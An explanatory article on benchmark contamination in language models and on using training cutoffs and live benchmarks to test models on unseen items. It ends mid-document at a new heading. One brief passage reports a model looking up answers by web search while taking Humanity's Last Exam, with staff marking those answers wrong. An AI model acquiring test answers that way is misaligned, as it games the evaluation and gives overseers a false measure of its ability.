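# Training-data contamination and temporal holdout tests for language models whose training data is undisclosed

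## What contamination is and why researchers use dates to test for it

Data contamination is the presence of test items, their answers, or close equivalents in a machine learning model's training data. It is a particular problem for large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the web. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are public, so copies end up on the web, where developers collect training data, and a model's score then partly measures memory. Leading developers mostly do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for copies. Outsiders can use dates instead, because a model cannot have memorised a question first written after its training data ended.

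Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. Post-training covers the later stages, such as instruction tuning (practice on example requests and replies) and reinforcement learning (reward for good answers), and may use newer data. The cutoff is the date at which the training data ends. People outside the company usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model text and read its replies but cannot see its weights, its training data or the probabilities it assigns to words.

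### One question, from exam to score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US high-school competition. One problem on the 2025 exam was to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. Contestants write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 32,768 subsets. Of these, 4,096 contain no multiple of 81, 1,024 contain no multiple of 25, and 256 contain neither. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 subsets with a least common multiple of 2025. The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the answer is 237.

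AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7* now gives the question with three differently worded solutions that all reach the answer 237, and any web crawler can collect a page like that.

Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.5's attempt at this question in the system card, the technical report that accompanies the model. The model correctly reached 27,904, then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. This left 27,903/32,768, a fraction that does not reduce. Its numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237.

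Anthropic read this as a sign of memorisation, searched the training corpus, and found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers remained despite its efforts to remove them. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 92.77% on AIME 2025 without tools, and the company warned that contamination may have inflated the figure but did not estimate by how much. The transcript is little help in estimating the effect, because a model that has seen a question might have solved it anyway. In this case, the model made only one slip and might well have solved the problem properly on another try.

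### What counts as exposure

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, give a formal definition. Let T be the training data of model M, and let b(x, x′) equal 1 when two texts count as the same and 0 when they do not. Then

f(M, x) = 1 if T contains some x′ with b(x, x′) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

An item with f = 1 is an exposed item. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing b, which is up to the researchers. A strict b counts only verbatim copies, while a loose one also counts paraphrases and translations, so the same corpus can look clean under a strict b and heavily contaminated under a loose one.

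Researchers also disagree about whether a test question that appears in training data without its answer counts as contamination. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, count it as "input contamination", which they distinguish from exposure to the question and answer together. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, require a leak that gives some signal of the correct answer, so a question alone generally does not qualify. The broader definition is safer for a model with undisclosed data, since an outsider can rarely tell whether the corpus also contained the answer.

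*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies forms of exposure by the safeguard each one defeats. This suits readers of a published score, who mostly want to know what could still have inflated it despite the precautions taken.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, verbatim, paraphrased or translated | The AIME question on a wiki | Keeping the item private; removing copies from the corpus |
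| Derivative | The source document behind the item | Published case reports behind a private genomics benchmark | Control over sources; questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome, reported after the date the test pretends it is | The discovery of a gene that the model is supposed to predict | Questions still unresolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | New word problems on an old template | Changing names and numbers; generating fresh instances |
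| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | An answer key that the model finds by web search | Isolation from the network; review of transcripts |

Exposure counts as direct rather than derivative if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. A paraphrase of a test question is therefore direct exposure, even if a text search would miss it. A private test set prevents direct exposure but leaves the other four routes open, so a developer's assurance that a test set is private does not rule out contamination.

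Direct exposure can be obvious from a model's output. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of real software bugs, in which one model used up to 15 turns per task to try to extract memorised details from three others. All three reproduced the original fix or task text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The audit also found a case close to the derivative type. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes even if the benchmark had been kept private.

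The distributional type is the most debatable form of contamination. Palavalli and colleagues would call much of it ordinary learning, and in their experiments with GPT-2 Large, extra training on similar but separate material often helped about as much as extra training on the test items. Whether this undermines a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Familiarity with a template is not a problem for a test of school algebra, but it is a serious problem for a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

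Answers that a model acquires during a test don't come from its training data, so using them isn't contamination. It belongs to the wider category of leakage, which is any use of an answer that the test assumes the model lacks. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with web search turned on, its staff reviewed suspicious transcripts and marked answers wrong if they confirmed that the model had looked them up.

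### How developers look for copies, and why outsiders cannot

A developer that holds the training corpus can search it for test items. The usual method cuts each item into overlapping runs of n words or tokens (word fragments), called n-grams, and looks for the same runs in the training documents. Developers use different thresholds. According to Ravaut and colleagues, the GPT-3 team flagged any item that shared 13 consecutive words with the corpus, the GPT-4 team looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and the PaLM team flagged an item only if at least 70% of its 8-word runs appeared in the corpus. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-token runs with any evaluation, documents containing five or more exact question-answer pairs, and documents carrying a "canary string", a marker that benchmark authors insert so that developers can filter out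 the benchmark's files. The five-pair rule misses a page with a single question, and Anthropic found that formatting changes let other copies through.

These filters miss almost all reworded test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could measure this because they studied Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes the training data. They converted all of the model's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data into numerical vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. They took the nearest neighbours of each test item and had a language model judge which were "semantic duplicates", meaning that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found duplicates for at least 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a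 set of basic Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large body of code will contain many such functions that nobody copied from a test. Even so, duplicates can raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on synthetic duplicates of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate of about 4 per 10,000 training items, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR items that they had not duplicated. Because Olmo 3's training data is open, they were also able to find verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle benchmark in its reinforcement-learning data, an error that its developers have since fixed.

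Outsiders cannot run such a search for most leading models, because the developer would have to disclose the training data and make it accessible. Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that the training data had not been disclosed for any of them. Angulo and colleagues argue that "unknown" is therefore often the honest entry for a closed model, and that evaluators should record it and give the reason. In their audit of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, only 5% fully documented a control for direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination.

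### Searching the public web instead

Outsiders can still search the places that a developer probably collected from. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They joined each question to its correct answer, searched for the result on Bing, and kept pages that matched closely, allowing for small changes in wording. Then they checked whether Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on, had indexed those pages. The share of items they found ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, whose authors wrote it from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions.

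The effect on scores was mixed. The model Yi 6B got 67% of the clean C-Eval items right and 81% of those that appeared online with their answers, but exposure made little consistent difference on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Such comparisons are imperfect because the questions that people copy around the web may be easier than the rest. Still, the method found copies well where Li and colleagues could check it. They estimated that 8.3% of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, was contaminated for Llama 2, whose developer had reported 8.4%. For MMLU, they estimated 8.7% and the developer had reported 11%.

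Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can search a public web crawl instead, but the results depend heavily on which crawl they choose. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the share of benchmark items that appear in successive Common Crawl snapshots. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share was 0.7% in one 2025 snapshot and 74.2% in the next one listed. For AIME 2024, it ranged from 3.3% to 40%. An outsider who does not know which snapshots a developer used, or how the developer filtered them, cannot tell from these figures whether a particular model was trained on the benchmark items. Public crawls also lack the data that developers buy or commission privately.

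### The argument from dates

A temporal holdout, or post-cutoff test set, avoids the search altogether. It consists only of items that first became public after the model's training data ended, and it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The item first appeared after date D.
2. No training data postdates D.
3. Nothing equivalent to the item existed before D.
4. The model cannot look the answer up during the test.

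If all four hold, the model's answer cannot come from exposure to the item. Later sections test each premise.

Each of these premises needs qualification. The relevant date for an item is the date its answer became available, because a question written in June about a discovery made in March is new only in its wording. The premise about training data covers post-training as well as pre-training, and D may be either the developer's stated cutoff or an effective cutoff that researchers estimate from the model's behaviour. "Equivalent" has to include source documents that reveal the answer, and the Olmo 3 results suggest that an earlier equivalent nearly always exists for routine programming exercises. The premise that the model cannot look things up fails for any product with web search switched on.

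Whether the AIME question can serve as a holdout depends on the model as well as the question. A 2025 exam was not a holdout for Claude Opus 4.5, because its training corpus contained AIME solutions, but the same question could be one for a model whose training data all ended in 2024. If one of the argument's premises fails, the date no longer guarantees that the item is uncontaminated, and the score may or may not be inflated. Even if every premise holds, a new problem can follow an old template, so a temporal holdout does little against distributional contamination.

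Researchers use dates in two ways. One is to avoid contamination by scoring models only on new items. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, and their leaderboard shows a warning beside any model released after the competition. Using the release date is cautious and works even if the developer never names a cutoff, because a model's original training data must predate its release. They rely on the competition organisers to check that problems are original by comparing them with earlier ones.

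The other use is to detect contamination, by comparing accuracy on old and new items. Balunovic and colleagues report strong signs of it in AIME 2024. Mahdavi et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, tested models on timestamped problems from an online mathematics forum. They found that accuracy fell markedly on newer problems and suggested that exposure to the older ones might explain the drop. However, Ravaut and colleagues cite work on programming tasks in which performance did not always drop after the cutoff. Detection requires more than avoidance does, because the old and new items must also be equally hard and alike in every other way that affects the score. Dates alone cannot rule out the possibility that accuracy fell because the newer problems were harder.

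## When a model's training data ends: stated cutoffs and how to estimate them

A temporal holdout depends on a date after which nothing entered the model's training data. Some developers publish no cutoff, and others use the term for different things, so a stated cutoff may not be that date. Outsiders can also estimate a cutoff from the model's behaviour, but the available methods mostly find the point where the model's knowledge becomes thin, which can come months or years before the data ends. Using the model's release date as the limit is cruder but often safer.

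### What a stated cutoff can mean

A stated cutoff can be the date when the pre-training data ends, the date when all the training data ends, or the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge reliable. A temporal holdout test needs the date when all the training data ends.

*Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation for a model released in September 2026, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which means "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but an Anthropic help page puts the end of the training data at July 2025. A tester who relied on the February date would treat an exam from May 2025 as unseen, although its solutions could be in the training data.

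The reliable cutoff and the end of the training data are easy to confuse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same Anthropic help page gives August 2025 as the end of the training data. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark of models that manage investment portfolios, lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and puts the end of the training data around January 2026. At least one source must be wrong about when the data ended, and a tester who can't find out which one is wrong should use the later date.

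Post-training data can be much newer than pre-training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, gives two examples. NVIDIA's pre-training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025, and its post-training data runs to May 2026. For Grok 4.6, xAI used data "generated as late as June 2026" in what it calls supplemental training. These later stages matter a great deal for contamination because post-training data often consists of tasks with answers, as benchmarks do. The logic puzzles copied into Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data are an example.

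Researchers sometimes infer more from a stated cutoff than it supports. *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on promoting entertainment, uses only content released since January 1, 2026. Because the latest stated cutoff among the models it tests is December 2025, for GPT-5.5, *ECP-Bench* concludes that no model could have memorised the content. But the January 2025 cutoff it cites for Google's Gemma 4 covers only pre-training, so Gemma 4's post-training data may have included content from 2026.

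Stated cutoffs are also imprecise. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes the documented dates it uses as approximations, accurate to the month. A cutoff of "June 2026" could mean the first or last day of the month, so it is safer to start the test set in July.

### Stated cutoffs in late 2026

Kadam reviewed developers' documentation in October 2026 and found stated cutoffs from June 2024 to June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for every current model that month, and its latest version gives the same date for Claude Fable 5.2. The overview gives one date per model and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the separate reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs. The table combines dates from these pages with those in *ECP-Bench*.

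| Model | Stated date | What the date covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Single date in the model overview |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | Pre-training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | September 2025; May 2026 | Pre-training; post-training |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | "Knowledge cutoff" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025; July 2025 | Reliable knowledge; training data |
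| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | "Knowledge cutoff" |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | Pre-training |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | Stated cutoff, stage not specified |

Some stated cutoffs are as late as June 2026, so a holdout for the newest models can draw on only a few months of material. Older cutoffs also need caution, because one cannot tell from a single "knowledge cutoff" whether post-training used newer data. Google, for example, published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, at least eleven months after the model's stated cutoff.

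Kadam found no stated cutoff from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, but other researchers list dates for some of these developers' models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test on human-written puzzles, counts Moonshot's Kimi K3 among six models with a developer-stated cutoff of April 2026 or earlier. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a competitive programming benchmark, both give July 2024 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found no date from DeepSeek for that model, but their test of its knowledge also pointed to July 2024. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* gives December 2024 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, while Pęzik and colleagues give July 2025, though possibly for a different version.

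Even when a developer states a cutoff date, secondary sources can get it wrong. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues (2026), in *Vibenix*, a study of automated software packaging, cite OpenAI's model page for June 1, 2024. Kadam also gives June, so June is the better-supported date. A cutoff in a paper's appendix is worth checking against the developer's documentation before anyone builds a test on it.

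Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary includes the latest date on which they acquired or collected the data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish the period over which they collected their datasets and to say whether collection is continuing. A collection date is more useful for a holdout than a date of reliable knowledge, because text collected by March cannot have been written in April. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so a developer may be able to give one broad period for many datasets.

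### Estimating a cutoff from the model's surprise

A model that has seen one version of a text many times should predict that version better than earlier or later ones. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to estimate a separate effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia. A source's effective cutoff is the date of the version that the model predicts best.

The method measures perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of N tokens,

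perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) ).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The procedure for Wikipedia has five steps:

1. Take 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages and download the version of each that was live in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
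3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that was briefly just a redirect.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

The low point is not always sharp, so Cheng and colleagues recommend reading the result as a spread of likely dates. The result is otherwise fairly stable, since models of different sizes trained on the same data reached their low point at the same date, and samples of 100 pages gave results consistent with those from the full 5,000.

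The method works well when the training data contains one dominant version of Wikipedia. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest around that month. For newer models, the method can give a date years before the training data ends. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was around mid-2019. FalconRW was trained on web crawls that ran to February 2023, with everything from wikipedia.org removed. Other websites had copied Wikipedia pages, however, so the model still matched Wikipedia, most closely the versions from around January 2020.

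Cheng and colleagues could explain these mismatches because the training data was open. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens, looked for near-copies of each Wikipedia page, and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. They found two causes:

- **New web crawls contain a lot of old text.** A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia pages as they stood in any year back to 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, and the largest group dated from around the time of the perplexity minimum.
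- **Deduplication misses near-copies.** Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters let through copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Many old versions of a page therefore survive alongside a single new one.

Deduplication can make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, the sharp minimum at March 2020 had disappeared and the effective cutoff was earlier. Deduplication had removed the repeats of the March 2020 copy, while older copies from the web remained.

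These results help estimate how current a model's knowledge is, but they are unsafe to use as cutoffs in a contamination test. The perplexity minimum shows when most of the copies date from, but a holdout test requires the date of the last one. Anyone who took mid-2019 as the end of RedPajama's training data would treat nearly four years of potentially exposed material as unseen.

News articles are better for estimating a cutoff, because each has a single publication date and articles published after the cutoff are absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity on 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the dataset's web crawls end.

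The method requires the model's probability for each token of a supplied text. A tester with only black-box access cannot get these probabilities, which rules out most leading commercial models. Cheng and colleagues tested some models with undisclosed training data, but put the results in an appendix because they could not check them.

### Estimating a cutoff from questions about the news

A tester with black-box access can ask a model about events that nobody could have predicted and see how recent the events can be before it stops answering correctly. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench for this. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They reviewed the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They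 rejected questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

The test prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second language model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The last step is to find the dates at which the average score drops. Pęzik and colleagues use PELT, an algorithm that divides a sequence into segments without being told how many to find. It chooses the division that minimises

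(total cost of the segments) + β × (number of change points).

A segment's cost, when looking for shifts in an average, is usually the sum of squared differences between its scores and their mean. Adding a change point always reduces this cost a little, so the penalty β keeps the algorithm from treating every fluctuation as a break. The table compares the change points for eight models with the developer's date and the date the model gave when asked. All the dates come from Pęzik and colleagues, except June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, which is better supported than the date they give.

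| Model | Stated by developer | Self-reported | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
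| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Grok 4 is the clearest case. Its average stayed near 1.7 out of 2 from the start of 2021 until late 2024, then fell in two steps a few weeks apart, in line with xAI's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B's average dropped once, from 0.72 to 0.19, in September 2023, nine months before OpenAI's stated cutoff.

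### Refusal, ignorance and thin coverage

A low score can mean that the model didn't know the answer or that it declined to give one. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data includes later events. Pęzik and colleagues therefore track refusals as well as scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate rose from 28.7% in the first period to 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third.

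Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell after its first change point, in February 2023, because it refused more questions. Its answers were just as accurate as before. If a refusal scores 0, the average score on answered questions is the overall average divided by the share of questions answered, which is 1.25/0.713 ≈ 1.75 before February 2023 and 0.93/0.532 ≈ 1.75 after it. Pęzik and colleagues think the change point may mark the end of an initial round of pre-training, after which the model learned from more limited data. The model may have refused more because its knowledge of recent events was patchier, but the scores alone are not enough to show that a training phase ended.

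The same calculation suggests that GPT-OSS-120B did worse mainly because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Its average on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28, so refusals account for only a small part of the decline.

February 2023 is also a suspiciously common date. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Moonshot, Mistral, Amazon and Cohere, had their first change point on February 19 or 26 of that year. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within about a week of each other. A more likely cause is something the models share, such as the questions or the coverage of a web crawl that many of them use. The questions cannot have become much harder, because Grok 4 kept answering them well, but a small increase in difficulty might affect weaker models. The date for GPT-OSS-120B, September 3, 2023, is also somewhat suspect, because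 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models had a change point on the same day.

Thin coverage of recent events can make a model's training data seem to end too early. When a developer collects the data, people have had years to write about an event from 2021 but only weeks to write about the latest news, so the data contains far fewer accounts of recent events. Smaller models also retain less of their training data. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma 3 models in the table, but the detected date for the 4B model is four months earlier than the final one for the 27B model. Meta's Llama 3.1 models show the same pattern, with final change points in March 2023 for the 8B version and September 2023 for the 70B version. One small Qwen model scored so badly throughout that the algorithm found no change point. Later training can also make a model forget things it learned earlier, so it may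 fail to recall an event that its training data covered.

This makes the test much better at showing that a stated cutoff is too early than at confirming one. If a model reliably gives correct answers to unpredictable questions about events after its stated cutoff, and could not look the answers up, it must have learned from later data. GPT-3.5 Turbo may be an example. OpenAI's stated date is September 2021, but the model's final drop came in April 2022, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the intervening months. A few correct answers are not enough to show that a stated cutoff is too early. Pęzik and colleagues examined a model that got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) from after its cutoff, which they attribute to guesswork and scoring errors. For instance, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and the scoring model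 might accept this.

Repeated wrong answers about a month's news are weaker evidence of when the training data ends, because a model that answers almost no questions about that news correctly could still have been trained on a copy of a benchmark question from that month. A detected cutoff is therefore a poor start date for a holdout if it is earlier than the cutoff the developer states.

### Why asking the model does not work

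The simplest method is to ask a model when its training data ends, but the answers are often badly wrong. Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff and two years before its knowledge of the news declined.

A model has no record of when its training data was collected. It can only repeat a date that developers taught it or that appeared in its training text, or infer one from what it learned in training. September 2021 looks like a date picked up from text, because it was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the early models behind ChatGPT, and many ChatGPT replies on the web mention it. GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 also gave September 2021 as their cutoff, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may instead have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very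 cautious in describing its own knowledge.

Some models do give the right date. GPT-4o answered October 2023, which matched both OpenAI's date and the detected one. But a correct answer adds little if the model is only repeating a date it was trained to give. Llama 3.3 gave Meta's stated date of December 2023, although its final change point was three months earlier. A tester who already has the developer's date learns nothing from the match, and one who doesn't have it cannot tell whether the model is more like GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120B.

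### The release date as an upper bound

A model's release date limits how late its training data can run, even if the developer states no cutoff. MathArena uses this date for its warnings. *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists 16 model configurations and found no stated cutoff for six of them, so it checked that those six were released before the test problems. *CLQT* also relies on release dates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3. Its live test began on June 15, 2026, after every model in it had been released, so the test did not require knowing any of the cutoffs.

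The bound is firm for open-weight models, because a downloaded file does not change. As Pęzik and colleagues point out, it is less reliable for models available only through a company's servers. The company can update a model without changing its name, so by the time of the test it may have learned from newer data. Some companies offer fixed versions, often called snapshots, and a tester should use one where possible. In chat products, the developer may also put recent facts in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) or let the model search the web. Neither changes the training data, but both can supply knowledge from after the release date.

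The release date must also belong to the exact version under test. Pęzik and colleagues give January 22, 2025 as the release date of DeepSeek-R1-0528, but the original R1 came out that month. The "0528" stands for May 28, so if a test relied on the January date, the newer version could have been trained on test questions published in the following four months.

The main drawback of basing a test on a model's release date is that it excludes usable questions. Monis and colleagues list a cutoff of May 31, 2024 for GPT-5 mini and a release date of August 7, 2025. A test based on the release date would exclude more than 14 months of questions that may not be in the model's training data. For Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff in June 2026 and a release on September 1, it would exclude at most three months.

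Monis and colleagues used both release dates and stated cutoffs. Their test tasks came from software changes made between August 1 and November 20, 2025. The OpenAI models in the study came out between August 5 and 7, and they accepted the overlap of about a week because they thought it unlikely that OpenAI had changed its training data so close to release. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October, during the test period, so for that model they relied on Anthropic's statement that its training data ended in July.

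## Building test sets from material newer than the training data

Once testers have a cutoff date for a model's training data, they need questions newer than that date. Any fixed set of questions becomes too old when developers release models trained on later data, so several groups run "live" benchmarks, which keep adding new, dated items.

### From a dated source to a score

Building a live benchmark takes six steps:

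1. Choose a source that publishes new items on known dates and offers some way to check the answers.
2. Record when each item and its answer first became public. This can be earlier than the date on the page where the tester found them.
3. Collect the items and drop any that a program or a human grader cannot score reliably.
4. Verify the answers, for example by running the official solution.
5. Score each model only on items later than its cutoff, or later than its release if the developer states no cutoff.
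6. Add new items regularly and retire those that no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from competitive programming problems on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, starting with contests in May 2023. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so readers can compare models on problems from a chosen period. They left out problems that accept several correct answers, because their scoring compares a program's output with a fixed one, and the hardest contests, where models of the time solved almost nothing. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests but LeetCode does not, so for LeetCode they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. Several models did much worse on problems from after their cutoff or release date, which Jain and colleagues took as a sign of contamination.

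LiveBench, also from 2024, covers subjects including coding, data analysis and mathematics, and its maintainers add questions over time. Balunovic and colleagues say its mathematics questions are slightly harder than those in MATH, an older set of competition problems. They also say that in some of them, the model fills in blanks in a proof.

AntiLeakBench builds questions from facts that have changed, such as who holds a particular office. A model that relies on memorised text will give the old answer. But a model cannot work out a new office-holder's name by reasoning, so the question is only fair if it comes with a text that contains the answer, in which case it mostly tests reading comprehension.

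### Live benchmarks for mathematics and software repair

MathArena tests models within hours of a competition, or a few days at most. Its team copies the problems from the official source and checks them by hand for errors. Each model answers every question four times. A program converts the answers to a standard symbolic form and compares them with the official ones. A language model judges the answers separately, and the team inspects any disagreement between the two.

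New problems can still be easy for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena a year after its launch, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. By September 18, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had both scored 100% on the AIME, according to figures *TCSAlgBench* (2026) took from MathArena's website. The MathArena team still maintains only one of its original 2025 benchmarks, which uses problems from Project Euler, a website that keeps adding mathematics problems for people to solve by programming.

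MathArena now puts more weight on research questions. For its ArXivMath benchmark, a language model drafts questions from the abstracts of new mathematics papers and checks that each is well posed, self-contained and impossible to derive from earlier work. A member of the team then reviews them. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the questions from January to April 2026 and 84% on the June edition, though the two editions may differ in difficulty.

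Software repair needed fresh tasks for a similar reason. Kadam reports that the best system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. OpenAI had already stopped using that benchmark because of contamination. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collects new tasks from GitHub automatically. It started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to issues (bug reports and feature requests) in Python projects, and kept the roughly 153,400 that a project had accepted, that resolved a single issue and that came with tests. A language model then tried to work out how to install each project, and succeeded for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

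A task counts as valid if at least one of the new tests fails on the old code, every failing test passes after the official fix, and no passing test breaks. These criteria left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The tests can still be unfair, because developers often write them after the fix. AI Engineer's *SWE-rebench* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Ibragim Badertdinov, gives the example of a test that requires an error message's exact wording, so a correct repair with a different message fails. The team checks the final tasks by hand and collects 10% more than it needs, because some defects appear only when a model attempts the task.

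The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard highlights a model's result in red if the test set includes tasks created before the model's release. The team added tasks from the previous month for most of the benchmark's history, but AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a move to larger, less frequent batches in spring 2026. Badertdinov (2026) selected 111 hard tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript from the July snapshot for *SWE-rebench-07-2026*. SWE-bench-Live (2025) is a similar benchmark with its own automated task collection.

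| Benchmark | Source | Refresh | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Problems from new contests | 511 problems by May 2024 |
| MathArena, competitions | Official contest papers | New competitions each year | 30 AIME and 33 HMMT problems in February 2026 |
| MathArena, ArXivMath | Abstracts of new papers | Monthly editions | 103 questions from January to April 2026 |
| SWE-rebench | Resolved GitHub issues | Monthly, then larger batches | 57 tasks for February 2026; 110 for March to May |
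| SWE-bench-Live | Resolved GitHub issues | Monthly, as planned in 2025 | 1,565 tasks by June 2025 |

For programming, Kadam's October 2026 review uses the newer LiveCodeBench Pro and includes only contests held after the training cutoff of every model compared.

### Whether a new item is really new

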